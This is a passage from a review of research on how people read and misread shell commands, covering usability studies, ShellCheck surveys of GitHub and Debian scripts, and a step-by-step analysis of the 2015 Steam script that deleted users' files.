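Horowitz and Heer showed participants a script, told them that a code assistant had written it, and asked whether it was correct. The script reads names one at a time from a text file and deletes the folder matching each name. The file contains a blank line. When the script reaches that line, `LINE` is empty, the argument becomes `users/`, and `rm` deletes the folders of all the users. The quotation marks are where guides recommend, but they don't prevent this. A reader could see from the script alone that an empty name would be disastrous, but would have to open the text file to find out whether it contained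 one.

Of the tasks in these studies, this one is the most similar to approving an agent's command, because participants had to judge destructive code that they believed a machine had written. Horowitz and Heer don't report how many participants noticed the danger before the display showed it to them, or give any success rate or completion time for the four tasks. They note that participants discovered the blank line, but the participants had the tool's help.

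Horowitz and Heer report ratings and comments. All seven participants rated the line-by-line feedback and the protection of their files 5 out of 5, and they rated the tool's helpfulness with the tasks 4.9 on average. The study did not compare them with people reading the same code in an ordinary editor. Horowitz and Heer acknowledge that they designed the tasks to suit the tool, that the sample was small (all men aged 28 to 42) and that recruiting through social media probably attracted people who already liked the idea.

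The comments give some idea of how people with shell experience read commands. One participant said of a search pattern that he could "kind of know" what it did but wasn't sure, and was glad to see the output. Another said that without the tool "you only see the pieces of the pipeline", and not the data moving through it. The second comment fits the memory-load explanation quite well, because with the display he didn't have to imagine each intermediate result. But it is one person's impression, and it doesn't show that he would have got the results wrong without the tool.

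ShellVis shows only one pass through a loop at a time, and a participant pointed out that a user could miss something odd in a pass they hadn't selected. In the deletion task, the dangerous pass was the one for the blank line. Another participant wanted to see the command as the shell runs it, after expansion, and Horowitz and Heer agreed that this would expose many quoting mistakes. ShellVis didn't show the expanded command, so users still had to work out part of the answer from the typed line.

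### What experienced users say about their own mistakes

Before showing anyone the tool, Horowitz and Heer asked about past problems with shell scripts. Most answers were about writing scripts. People couldn't remember the right command or option, and several blamed this on using the shell too rarely. This agrees with the 1990 finding that expertise can fade without use. Only one person complained at this stage about being unable to see what a script was doing, though others raised it after using a tool that showed them.

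Several participants had been through disasters. One called himself extremely paranoid, because "I have seen files disappear", and said it was hard to recover them. He and two others said they put `echo` in front of a destructive command as a dry run, so that the shell prints the command instead of running it. Others make backups, although one admitted that backups are annoying and that people may forget to make them. One participant sometimes tries a script on a single file first.

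A dry run with `echo` would have caught the fault in the deletion script. `echo rm -rf "users/$LINE"` prints `rm -rf users/` when it comes to the blank line, and anyone who reads the output would probably notice. But a dry run with `echo` can still delete or overwrite files. `echo` affects only the command directly after it, so `echo cd build; rm -rf *` still runs the deletion. `echo` also does not stop redirection, so testing `sort f > f` by typing `echo sort f > f` replaces the contents of `f` with the words "sort f".

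People with years of experience who still test destructive commands this way don't fully trust their own reading, and we think they are right not to. It's hard to estimate how often they misread commands. Someone who remembers two disasters in ten years may have misread anywhere from two commands to two hundred, since most misreadings do no damage and go unnoticed.

Horowitz and Heer say they found no formal studies of the challenges of shell scripts, and they cite none of the papers from Doane's group. Those papers don't contradict their statement, because Doane and her colleagues studied single lines typed at a terminal, not scripts. The older work is therefore the closer match for the question of how well people understand one-liners.

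### How much anyone has measured directly

Records of real use can show only some of the errors people make. In the 1980s Saul Greenberg (not the Greenberg behind Smoosh) collected the commands that 168 people typed into csh, an older Unix shell. *Unix Data Description* lists 55 novice programmers, 36 experienced programmers, 52 computer scientists and 25 people who did not program. For each command, the log contains the line, the current directory, any alias used and a code for any error that csh reported, such as unmatched quotation marks, a missing or ambiguous redirection, or a file pattern that matched nothing.

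A researcher could use these logs to calculate how often each group typed something that csh rejected, although Greenberg's description gives no such rates. But the logs don't record what people expected to happen, so they miss the mistakes that matter most for reading, where a command runs without an error but does something the user didn't expect. If someone ran `sort f > f` and lost the file's contents, csh would have reported no error, and the log would look the same as for a successful command.

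A more recent study did show finished commands to its participants. *RACONTEUR* (2024) presents a program that uses a language model to explain shell commands, particularly malicious ones. The evaluation used 20 malicious and 20 harmless commands, each with an explanation by RACONTEUR or one of three other language models. Participants rated the explanations for qualities such as correctness and completeness. They rated RACONTEUR's explanations the most correct for malicious commands and a close second to GPT-4's for harmless ones.

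Participants saw each command together with an explanation, so the ratings don't show how well they could read the command alone. Judging whether an explanation is correct also requires understanding the command, and someone who doesn't understand it may give a high rating to an explanation that is merely fluent and confident. The experimenters could have measured reading accuracy directly by first asking participants what each of the 40 commands would do.

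Researchers have studied how people read other kinds of code far more than how they read shell commands. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. Researchers measured comprehension in very different ways, including correct answers, time taken, people's ratings of their own understanding and physiological signals. There is no agreed definition, so "comprehension" often means whatever a particular experiment measured, which makes the results difficult to compare.

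Wyrich and colleagues' review defines code as understandable to the extent that a reader can see its purpose. That is reasonable for most code but not enough for a shell command. Someone who says that `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"` is meant to delete temporary files has understood its purpose but missed that it will try to delete everything under the current directory. In an experiment where the question was "What is this command for?", that answer would be counted as correct.

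Collections of commands with English descriptions have a similar limitation. *NL2Bash* (2018) pairs Bash one-liners with descriptions of what they do. It includes pipelines and command substitution but leaves out redirection, variable assignment and compound statements, on the grounds that such commands "need to be interpreted in context". That is a good reason, but a reading test based on this collection would miss much of what makes commands easy to misread.

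There is very little direct evidence on how people read shell commands. Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky gave users a comprehension task in 1990, but the abstract gives no scores. ShellVis users read two pieces of code with the effects displayed, but nobody published how many of them were right. There seems to be no published figure for how often experienced users correctly predict the effects of quoting, globbing or redirection. Such a study may exist in the literature on teaching or system administration, but the usual claims about how badly people read shell commands aren't based on one.

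### What a direct test looks like

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in Python of a sort that the shell lacks. Each of 32 students from introductory programming courses did five tasks. In each task, the student read a description of a small function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. The student then read an AI model's code for the function and predicted what that code would actually return for the same inputs, shown in a different order.

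Some of the code was deliberately wrong. One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. An incorrect version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned them the right way round. A student who assumed that the code did what the description asked would give the wrong answer. Students had to type the exact value they expected the code to return, or ERROR if they expected it to fail.

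Participants succeeded in only 52 of the 160 tasks (32.5%). Zi and colleagues identify causes that include unfamiliar Python syntax, non-native speakers' difficulty with English, and automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine has produced.

This percentage does not apply to people who know the shell, because the participants were beginners. Zi and colleagues chose beginners because earlier experiments had mostly used advanced students or professionals. Each task also required six predictions, so 32.5% is not the chance of getting any one of them right. An experienced programmer would surely do better on such short functions, but might not do well on `make 2>&1 > out`, because people don't learn the order in which Bash processes redirections by writing Python, even for years.

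The method is more useful here than the result. The experimenters asked separately what a function should do and what the code will do, so they could tell whether a student had misunderstood the purpose or misread the code. In a shell version using the `find` command above, experimenters could first explain that the writer wants to remove temporary files, then show the line and ask which files will be left.

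Wyrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Hofmeister and others in which professional developers found a defect in short pieces of C# faster when the names in the code were whole words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. Shell commands are full of abbreviations, such as `rm`, `-l` and `-rf`, which plausibly slow readers down too. But the names in a program are often new to its reader, whereas shell users have seen `rm` many times, so the comparison probably applies better to rarely used options than to common commands. The comparison also concerns reading speed, and someone can read `rm -rf $dir/*` quickly but misunderstand what it does.

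A Python function is also easier to test people on than a shell command, because the experimenter can list the function's inputs, while a command's result also depends on the state of the machine. Doane and colleagues partly addressed this in 1991 by keeping the list of files on the screen throughout. For `rm -rf $dir/*`, the experimenter would also have to show the value of `dir`. But printing `dir=""` above the command gives participants a strong hint about where the danger is, which people reading the same line in ordinary work usually don't get.

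## Quoting errors and other bugs in large collections of scripts

Researchers have far more data on the shell code people write than on how people read it. *Bash in the Wild* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined more than a million Bash scripts from GitHub. Other researchers have looked for bugs in Debian's installation scripts and in well-known open-source projects. These studies give a rough idea of which faults a reader will meet and how often, but much less information about whether the reader would notice them.

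### What a ShellCheck warning means

Dong and colleagues used ShellCheck, the usual linter for shell scripts. A linter warns of likely mistakes in code without running it. ShellCheck parses a script and, for each pattern it finds that often causes trouble, prints the location, a numbered code, a message and a severity level (error, warning, info or style). It has no information about which files will exist or what users will type when the script runs, so many of its warnings are about problems that may never occur.

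Code SC2086 marks an unquoted variable, with the message "Double quote to prevent globbing and word splitting." This line deserves the warning:

`mv $1 archive/`

Here `$1` stands for the first argument that the user gives to the script. The author can't know what names people will supply, and the shell would split one such as `old notes.txt`. Writing `"$1"` solves the problem. ShellCheck gives the same warning for the second command in this line:

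`pid=$(cat server.pid); kill $pid`

`kill` stops a running program by its number, which is stored in the file `server.pid`. A number contains no spaces or asterisks, so the missing quotation marks make no difference unless the file is corrupted.

Sometimes quoting a variable would break the command. `gcc $CFLAGS main.c` compiles a program with whatever options `CFLAGS` contains. If these are `-O2 -Wall`, the shell has to split them, because `gcc` rejects the quoted value as one malformed option. Dong and colleagues expect Bash to remain error-prone, partly because developers also use splitting deliberately.

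A quoting fault can also produce the right result by luck. Dong and colleagues give the example of the test `[ $x = "..." ]`, which works as long as `x` is a single word. If `x` holds `this is a sentence`, `[` receives too many arguments and reports an error. An `if` around the test treats the error as false, and the script carries on. False is the correct result here because the two strings differ, but it would be wrong if the test used `!=` instead of `=`.

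Code SC2115 is about deletion. It marks a recursive `rm` whose path would lead to the top of the file system, or to another system directory, if a variable in it were empty:

`rm -rf "$1"/*`

If someone runs the script without an argument, the pattern becomes `/*`, whether or not the variable is quoted. ShellCheck recommends `"${1:?}"`, which makes the script stop with an error if the argument is missing or empty.

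The next line is safe from that fault, because `rm` runs only if `dir` has a value:

`if [ "$dir" != "" ]; then rm -rf "$dir/"*; fi`

ShellCheck still warns about code that has a guard of this kind. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues put one around the destructive line in Steam's script, and ShellCheck 0.11.0 gave the same warning with and without the guard.

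They also found that a small change to the script makes the warning disappear while the fault remains. Suppose the script adds the slash when it sets the variable, as in `dir="$(find_dir)/"`, where `find_dir` stands for any command that prints a directory, and then runs `rm -rf "$dir"*`. If `find_dir` prints nothing, the pattern is still `/*`, but ShellCheck has no rule for this case. Writing `"${dir:?}"` would not help either, because the added slash means `dir` is never empty.

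### Warnings in 1.35 million scripts

GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so Dong and colleagues searched for files of up to 50,000 bytes with 25,000 queries, each covering a narrow range of sizes. They kept files whose first line names Bash as the interpreter and counted identical files once, which left 1,352,768 scripts from 516,659 repositories. They also collected 14,387 scripts from the 1,000 shell repositories with the most stars. They used ShellCheck 0.7.0, according to *An Empirical Study on Bash Language Usage in Github* (Li, 2021), the thesis behind the article.

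In the general collection, 80.9% of scripts had at least one report graded error, warning or info, compared with 53.5% in the popular collection. Dong and colleagues left out style reports. They treated the other three grades alike because they could find no official definition of the difference between them. The percentages therefore include a lot of mild advice. SC2086 itself is graded info, the lowest of the three.

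The figure for the general collection may be somewhat too high for GitHub as a whole, because short scripts are likely to be under-represented and longer scripts tend to have more warnings. Queries for common file sizes probably reached the limit of 1,000 results, and the number of results fell quickly only for files above about 10,000 bytes. Dong and colleagues say they don't know the real distribution of sizes.

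These are the five most frequent warnings in each collection, with the share of scripts that contain them:

| Code | What triggers it | General | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC2164 | `cd` with nothing to stop the script if it fails | 21.5% | 8.1% |
| SC2046 | An unquoted command substitution, `$(...)` | 20.9% | 9.5% |
| SC2162 | `read` without `-r`, which mangles backslashes in the input | 12% | not in top five |
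| SC2155 | Setting a variable in a way that hides a command's failure | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| SC2068 | An unquoted array, whose elements the shell splits again | 6% | 2.6% |
| SC2128 | An array without an index, which gives only its first element | not in top five | 3.2% |

The first warning applies to `cd build; rm -rf *`, where `rm` runs in the wrong directory if `build` doesn't exist. Dong and colleagues found that 38.1% of scripts in the general collection use `cd`, so roughly half of those have at least one `cd` with no protection against failure. The directory presumably always exists in most of them, and nothing goes wrong.

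SC2155 concerns lines that look safer than they are, such as `export dir=$(mktemp -d) || exit`. Here `mktemp -d` creates a temporary directory and prints its name. The `|| exit` ends the script only if `export` fails, and `export` succeeds even when `mktemp` fails. The script then continues with an empty `dir`, so a later `rm -rf "$dir"/*` would start deleting files from the root directory.

SC2086 isn't in the table, although Dong and colleagues use it as their example of a ShellCheck report and unquoted variables are among the best-known faults in shell code. The percentages are also hard to reconcile. Even if no popular script had more than one of the five listed warnings, together they would cover only 28.7% of popular scripts, but 53.5% have a warning of some kind. The remaining 24.8% would need at least ten other rules, none of which appears in more than 2.6% of scripts. That is possible,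 but it seems more likely that the table omits at least one very common rule. Dong and colleagues don't discuss this, so we can't tell from their article how many scripts contain an unquoted variable of the kind SC2086 marks.

The article also reports a correlation of 0.38 between the number of warnings and the size of the script, which it describes as moderately positive. This is about what we would expect, because longer scripts have more lines that can trigger warnings. It doesn't show that programmers make more mistakes per line as their scripts grow, and the article gives no figure per line, so we can learn very little about one-liners from the correlation.

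The frequency of the commands themselves may be more useful. `rm` appears in 33.1% of the general collection, more than any other program in GNU's basic tools, and redirection appears in over 60%. Anyone who regularly reads shell scripts will often see both, including in many lines that break a rule but still work.

### Bugs that developers fixed

Dong and colleagues studied real bugs separately. They searched the descriptions of commits (recorded changes to a project's files) for words such as "bug", "fix" and "mistake". They then randomly selected 200 of the matching commits, 20 from each of five large projects and 100 from the general collection. Three of the researchers, all proficient in Bash, inspected the commits individually and settled disagreements in weekly discussions.

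Some commits fixed more than one thing, so the total was 214 changes. Of these, 32 turned out to have nothing to do with a bug in a Bash script. The other 182 comprised 122 mistakes in the logic of the application, 57 misuses of Bash or of the commands it runs, and three errors of syntax. Dong and colleagues sorted the 57 by cause and considered whether ShellCheck could have found them:

| Cause | Bugs | Could ShellCheck find them? |
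|---|---|---|
| Quoting | 9 | Mostly, if the quotation marks were missing; less often if the author had confused single and double ones |
| Files, paths and directories | 8 | No; most scripts assumed that something existed |
| Command options | 6 | Very few |
| Permissions | 6 | No |
| Error handling | 6 | Only for certain commands, such as `cd` |

The paper doesn't describe the causes of the other 22 bugs. Quoting was the most common cause identified, but it accounted for only about 5% of the 182 confirmed bugs. The error-handling bugs often involved a chain of commands that the programmer had assumed would all succeed. The usual fixes were to join the commands with `&&`, or to add `|| true` so that a harmless failure doesn't end the script.

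This sample has the opposite weakness to the ShellCheck counts, because it includes only faults that someone noticed and thought worth fixing. It misses quoting mistakes in scripts that have never been given a file name with a space in it, and mistakes that deleted the wrong file without anyone finding out. The article also doesn't separate bugs that developers spotted while reading from those found when a script failed or ShellCheck reported them, so we can't count the 57 fixes as successes or failures of careful reading.

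Two-thirds of the confirmed bugs were mistakes in application logic. To find these, a reader needs to know what the script is for. Someone could correctly predict every effect of a command and still not realise that it was meant to do something else.

### Debian's installation scripts

Researchers on the CoLiS project looked for bugs in a more uniform set of scripts. Debian is a widely used version of Linux, and many of its software packages include short scripts that run when someone installs, upgrades or removes them. The scripts run with root privileges, so a mistake can affect the whole machine. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) reports 28,814 such scripts in 12,592 packages, with 99% of the scripts written in the standard POSIX shell language.

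Their tools first translate each script into CoLiS, a language that the project designed to make the shell's hidden steps explicit. In CoLiS, for example, the author must mark where each argument and list of arguments begins and ends, so nothing depends on implicit splitting. The tools then use symbolic execution, working through the script with symbols in place of actual values, so that one pass covers many possible states of the machine. This produces a description of how the file tree after the script runs relates to the tree before it.

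Debian's policy sets requirements for these scripts. For instance, a script should give the same result if it runs twice, because an installation can fail halfway and start again. `dpkg`, the program that installs Debian packages, can call the scripts along 39 different paths, including attempts to recover from errors. The tools follow these paths and look for cases where a script fails or breaks a requirement.

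Becker and colleagues illustrate the method with `rancid-cgi`, a package whose first installation script removes an old configuration file, `/etc/rancid/apache.conf`. The analysis showed that the script fails if that path is a directory, because `rm` without `-r` can't remove directories. A person reading the script would probably assume that a path ending in `apache.conf` is a file. That is true on almost every machine, so it's debatable whether the person has misread anything.

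Other cited reports from Debian's bug tracker describe a wrong redirection, an incorrect test, a script that can fail silently and one that contains an invalid command. The most serious failure mentioned occurred in 2007, when a script removed files belonging to unrelated packages.

By 2020, according to Becker and colleagues, the project had found over 150 violations of Debian's policy that led to bug reports, and package maintainers had fixed more than half of them. *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts in Debian Software*, a later paper that covers a slightly smaller set of just over 27,000 scripts, reports that more than two-thirds of the violations were fixed. Neither paper says how many reports maintainers accepted or rejected, so the fixes are the best available sign that the bugs were real.

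That is about one report for every 190 scripts, whereas ShellCheck gave a warning for four out of five scripts on GitHub. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Debian's scripts are simpler than most, their maintainers know the distribution's policy, and the CoLiS tools check only for certain kinds of violation. But the gap is so wide that it would be unwise to use the number of ShellCheck warnings as an estimate of the number of bugs.

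The Debian results also provide little evidence about globbing. At the time of the 2020 paper, the translator rejected 23% of the scripts because they used features it didn't support, such as file patterns. So the analysis left out many of the lines whose effects depend on which files exist.

Becker and colleagues found that most variables in Debian's scripts work like constants, whose values the tools could fill in without running anything. A reader can also find these values further up the script, and may rightly conclude that leaving the variables unquoted does no harm there. Redirections were simple too, and nearly always just discarded a command's output.

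### Bugs that ShellCheck does not find

Lazarek and colleagues started with 116 documented bugs in 61 real shell programs, which they collected from question-and-answer sites, GitHub, Debian's bug tracker and several well-known disasters. They ran ShellCheck on all the programs at nearly its most verbose setting and counted a bug as caught if any warning was related to it, even if the warning didn't describe the actual problem.

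ShellCheck gave a related warning for 42 of the bugs, or 36%. Of those, 18 came from a single backup script that used `//` for comments, as in C, instead of `#`. Without that script, the count is 24 of at most 98 bugs. In seven of the 42 cases, ShellCheck still gave the same warning after the bug was fixed.

To show how much ShellCheck depends on the exact wording of a line, they also rewrote the programs containing those 42 bugs to look different but behave the same. ShellCheck then found none of the bugs. Because they designed the rewrites to expose this weakness, the result doesn't measure how often ShellCheck misses bugs in ordinary scripts.

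One of the 116 bugs was in a line that used `find` to list files and `xargs` to pass them to `mv`, much like this:

`find . -name "*.log" | xargs -I{} mv {} logs`

With `-I{}`, `xargs` runs `mv` once for each file and puts the file's name in place of `{}`. The line looks as if it collects the log files in a directory called `logs`. If that directory doesn't exist, only the last file survives, and quoting would not prevent this. The same thing happens with `mv $f $year` in the photograph script that Horowitz and Heer showed their participants.

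The paper mainly describes SaSh, a program that, like the CoLiS tools, uses symbolic execution to work out what a script could do. Lazarek and colleagues point out that almost any shell script is dangerous on some sufficiently strange machine, so a tool that reported every possible disaster would flag nearly every script. SaSh mostly assumes that commands succeed unless the script tests for failure, and it reports what could still go wrong. It found 115 of the 116 bugs and gave no false alarms on the fixed versions. But its bug categories came from a review of these same programs, so we would expect it to do well on them.

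The bug it missed was in `debootstrap`, which installs a basic Debian system in a directory. With the option `--print-debs`, it printed a list of packages and then deleted the directory that the user had named. Deleting a directory at the user's request is often correct, and it was a bug here only because users who ask for a list don't expect the program to delete a directory.

They then tried SaSh on public projects, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and the compiler for P4, a language for programming network equipment. In the weeks before they submitted the paper, they found 70 new bugs in 44 projects. They checked each one by hand and reported it with a fix. By the time they wrote the paper, maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes. Some of the other 43 may still have been waiting for an answer. Fifteen of the bugs were in the P4 compiler's build scripts, where the paper describes deletions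 that could destroy important data.

### From faults in scripts to mistakes in reading

Four out of five scripts in these studies contain something suspicious, but that doesn't show that programmers are bad at reading shell code. Some of the suspicious lines are harmless, and a person who approves `kill $pid` without comment may have understood it perfectly. To measure misreading from ShellCheck warnings, a researcher would first have to remove the harmless lines, which the warnings alone don't identify.

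The researchers also know very little about the people who wrote the scripts. Public repositories contain students' exercises and abandoned experiments as well as the work of specialists. Popular projects had fewer warnings, which might mean that their developers know the shell better, or that they ran ShellCheck and followed its recommendations. Dong and colleagues mention the second possibility, and Lazarek and colleagues say that over 60% of popular shell repositories on GitHub use ShellCheck. A script may therefore pass because its developer followed the linter's advice, which is a different skill from noticing the fault unaided.

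In a script, the cause of a fault can also be much farther from the damage than in a one-liner. In another `debootstrap` bug from the collection, a missing argument led the program to delete the current directory, which for the person who reported it was their home directory. The script was 518 lines long, and 276 lines separated the assignment that caused the problem from the `rm`. Readers may miss the connection partly because they forget the assignment or lose patience. Someone reading a single line has less to search, but may have no way of seeing the earlier assignment.

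A fault that survived code review would be better evidence. Many projects require a second person to read and approve a change before it becomes part of the code. If that person approved a line that later destroyed files, at least one reader besides the author had the chance to object and didn't. This is much closer to approving an agent's command, though in either case the approval alone wouldn't prove that the person misread the line.

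Surviving faults alone would also not give an error rate. If reviewers approved ten dangerous lines, the error rate depends on whether they caught ten others or a thousand. A useful study would start from confirmed bugs, find the change that introduced each one and check whether a second person had reviewed it. It would then search review comments for similar faults that reviewers had caught.

None of the studies described here does this. Lazarek and colleagues come closest with the 70 new bugs they found, since large projects such as Kubernetes normally review changes, but they don't report who had read the faulty lines. The database that Li describes contains the scripts, their ShellCheck reports and the message and date of each commit, but no record of reviews, so someone would have to collect those separately.

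Dong and colleagues' article may contain a Bash error that survived review. To illustrate a mistake in application logic, it shows a developer correcting `if [[ cmd1 && cmd2 && cmd3 ]]` to `if [[ cmd1 || cmd2 || cmd3 ]]`. Inside double square brackets, Bash only checks that the text `cmd1` isn't empty and doesn't run it as a command, so both versions are always true and the correction changes nothing. Perhaps the researchers meant `cmd1` and the others to stand for conditions, in which case the example is fine. If they meant commands, as the names suggest, all six researchers and the journal's reviewers missed the error.

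## Installers that deleted users' files

Most faulty deletion lines never hurt anyone, but companies and developers have released a few that destroyed users' files. Readers then argued online about what each line did. Their explanations are useful here because we can check them against the shell's rules.

### Steam, January 2015

Steam is Valve's program for buying and running games. On 14 January 2015, a user called keyvin opened issue 3671 on Valve's GitHub page for the Linux version. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces the text. keyvin had moved Steam's folder to another drive and left a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, so that Steam could still find it. Steam didn't start, couldn't find the folder even when keyvin pointed to it, and crashed. The next time keyvin started Steam, it reinstalled itself and everything looked fine. Then keyvin noticed that Steam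 had apparently deleted every file keyvin owned, including those on a 3-terabyte external drive used for backups. Most of the important files were also stored in the cloud, so keyvin called the loss a huge hassle but not a disaster.

Two more users reported losses in the same issue. According to GameZone, d00fy lost a home directory after starting Steam with its debugging option, and so did Onodera-punpun. Valve told GamesBeat that "only a handful of users" had reported the problem, all after moving Steam by hand (*Valve’s looking into file-erasing Steam bug on Linux*). Valve couldn't reproduce the bug but was adding checks. A writer at Techgage couldn't reproduce it either, but TechRaptor's *Major bug discovered Steam Linux* reports reproducing it on Fedora 21.

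The line that deleted the files is in `steam.sh`, the script that starts the program:

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

Its author had written "Scary!" in a comment directly above it. By 17 January the test version of Steam had a fix, which a reader posted under GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015):

`if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]; then rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*; fi`

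Three days later, Linux Today's *Linux Is Safe Again, Valve Fixes Steam Bug That Could Delete All* (2015) reported that Valve had fixed the Steam client.

### How the variable could become empty

Huynh's *Bash coding style*, a collection of shell advice and cautionary examples, includes a copy of the faulty script. Near the top, this line works out which folder the script is in:

`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

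`$0` is the name under which the script started. `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which normally leaves the folder. `cd` goes there, `echo $PWD` prints the folder's full path, and the shell stores the output in `STEAMROOT`. If Steam is in `/home/ann/Steam`, the result depends on how Ann starts the script from that folder:

| Command | `$0` | `${0%/*}` | `cd` | `STEAMROOT` |
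|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ann/Steam/steam.sh` | the same path | `/home/ann/Steam` | succeeds | `/home/ann/Steam` |
| `./steam.sh` | `./steam.sh` | `.` | succeeds | `/home/ann/Steam` |
| `bash steam.sh` | `steam.sh` | `steam.sh` | fails | empty |

In the last row there is no slash to remove, so `${0%/*}` is still `steam.sh`. `cd` fails because `steam.sh` is a file, so the shell skips the `echo` after `&&` and the command substitution produces no output. The script doesn't check whether `cd` worked, so it continues with an empty `STEAMROOT`.

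Virtual Curiosities incorrectly claims that `${0%/*}` itself becomes empty when `$0` has no slash. It also paraphrases the deletion as `rm -rf "${0%/*}/*"`, but those quotation marks would stop the shell from expanding the final `*`.

An empty `STEAMROOT` does no damage unless the script also runs `reset_steam`, the function that contains the deletion. In Huynh's copy, the script calls this function only if its first argument is `--reset`. The function then makes three checks, and an empty `STEAMROOT` can pass them all:

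- It stops if the Steam folder contains `steam_dev.cfg`, a file that marks a developer's copy. With an empty variable it looks for `/steam_dev.cfg`, which almost certainly doesn't exist.
- It stops if Steam is already running, which has nothing to do with the variable.
- It stops if it can't find the archive it needs to reinstall Steam. If the archive isn't in the Steam folder, it looks for the one that the Ubuntu package installs under `/usr/lib`.

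Next, the function tries to move the user's games into a hidden folder called `.save`, which is safe from the deletion because `*` doesn't match hidden names. If the variable is empty, this folder would be `/.save`, which an ordinary user normally can't create. The script doesn't check for that failure either.

This explains how the line could delete everything, but not how keyvin's computer came to run it. The three users moved Steam or started it in unusual ways, but none of the published accounts describes anyone typing `bash steam.sh`. Moving the folder isn't enough to explain the deletion, because if the shell can open the script through a path, it can normally change to the folder in that path too. Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024) suggests that a second unset variable triggered `reset_steam`, but in Huynh's copy only the `--reset` option does.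 Perhaps Steam passed `--reset` itself while recovering from the crash, or keyvin had a different version of the script.

The function also contains a clear case of a programmer misunderstanding a command. The comment "re-enable interrupts", meaning that Ctrl+C should work again, is followed by `trap '' INT`, which makes the shell ignore Ctrl+C. The command that restores it is `trap - INT`. Readers of a script usually can't tell what its author expected a line to do, but here they can from the comment. The mistake played no part in the deletion, and it is a single example.

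### The deletion, step by step

Suppose `STEAMROOT` is empty when Bash reaches `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`.

1. Bash divides the line into three words: `rm`, `-rf` and `"$STEAMROOT/"*`. The closing quotation mark doesn't end the last word, because no space follows it.
2. It replaces `$STEAMROOT` with nothing, which leaves `"/"*`.
3. It has nothing to split, because the expansion was inside quotation marks.
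4. It treats the asterisk, which is outside the quotation marks, as a file pattern. The pattern is now `/*`, so Bash replaces it with every visible name in the root directory, such as `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc`, `/home`, `/media` and `/usr`.
5. It starts `rm` with `-rf` and that list of names.

Valve's programmer had followed the usual advice to quote variables, but this did not prevent the deletion. Quotation marks stop the shell from splitting a value into separate words, but an empty value contains nothing to split. The blank line in Horowitz and Heer's deletion task causes damage in the same way.

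`rm` runs with the user's privileges here, and a user can delete a file only with permission to change the directory that contains it. `rm` therefore fails on most of `/bin` and `/usr`, but it continues after each failure. It can empty the user's home directory and external drives, which Linux attaches under `/media`. This matches what keyvin reported.

By default, GNU `rm` refuses to delete `/` recursively. A GamingOnLinux reader, gojul, suggested turning this protection on with an alias, `rm='rm --preserve-root'`. Another reader, DrMcCoy, replied that many distributions already have it on and that it doesn't help, because `rm` receives `/bin`, `/boot` and so on, not `/` itself. Bash also doesn't normally expand aliases in scripts, so the alias would have had no effect.

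A third reader, thelimeydragon, recommended creating a file named `-i` in any directory worth protecting. If someone runs `rm -rf *` there, the shell includes `-i` among the names, and `rm` treats it as the option that makes it ask before deleting. This wouldn't work for Steam's line. Even if the file were in the root directory, the shell would produce the name `/-i`, which doesn't begin with a hyphen, so `rm` would delete it like any other file.

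### Guards and what they miss

The `:?` guard that ShellCheck recommends would have stopped the script before `rm` started:

`rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*`

The colon matters, because `${STEAMROOT?}` without it accepts an empty value.

`set -u` makes a script exit when it uses a variable that has never received a value. As Huynh points out, it would not have caught the error in Steam's script, because the failed `cd` left the variable set to an empty string. With `set -u`, the script would also have exited near the start on most machines, where `$STEAM_DEBUG` is unset, until someone rewrote the line that tests it.

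Checking for failure on the line that sets `STEAMROOT` would have been more useful. In Bash, a plain assignment from `$(...)` returns the exit status of the command inside, so adding `|| exit 1` to that line would have ended the script when `cd` failed. `set -e` would have had the same effect there.

All of these accept any value that isn't empty. If someone puts `steam.sh` in the root directory and runs `./steam.sh` there, `STEAMROOT` is `/`, and the pattern `//*` matches the same directories as `/*`. Valve's fix accepts this value. Von, a GamingOnLinux reader, proposed checking that `STEAMROOT` is a directory, but `/` would pass that check too.

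A commenter on Slashdot (2015) described a stronger guard. PostgreSQL, a database program, puts a file called `PG_VERSION` in every database directory, and its more dangerous tools check for that file before they do anything. This table shows which guards would stop the deletion for each state of the variable:

| Guard | Unset | Empty | `/` | `/home/ann` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | no | no | no | no |
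| `rm`'s protection of `/` | no | no | no | no |
| `set -u` | yes | no | no | no |
| `${STEAMROOT:?}` | yes | yes | no | no |
| Valve's fix | yes | yes | no | no |
| Checking for a directory | yes | yes | no | no |
| Checking for a marker file | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row assumes that the marker file exists only in a real Steam folder. Steam's script already checked for a file, `steam_dev.cfg`, but it skipped the deletion if the file was present. When the variable is wrong, the script looks in the wrong place, doesn't find the file and goes ahead with the deletion. If the script had required a file to be present before deleting anything, the same error would have stopped it.

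Even a correct marker doesn't protect other files in the same folder. GamingOnLinux quotes a warning about Steam's uninstaller for Windows, which deletes the folder that contains Steam. If someone has installed Steam directly in `C:\Program Files\`, that folder also holds their other programs.

A deletion can be wrong even when the variable has the value its author intended. Huynh describes a 2012 bug in `n`, a program that switches between versions of Node.js. The program ran `rm -rf $N_PREFIX/$d` for the folders `bin`, `lib`, `share` and `include`, with `N_PREFIX` normally set to `/usr/local`. Other software also keeps files in those folders, and the command would delete them too. A reader could predict every argument correctly and still miss the problem if they didn't consider what else the folders contained.

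Guards are also easy to misread. A commenter at Hackaday, who admitted to rusty Bash, suggested a test that begins like this:

`if [ -z "$STEAMROOT"]`

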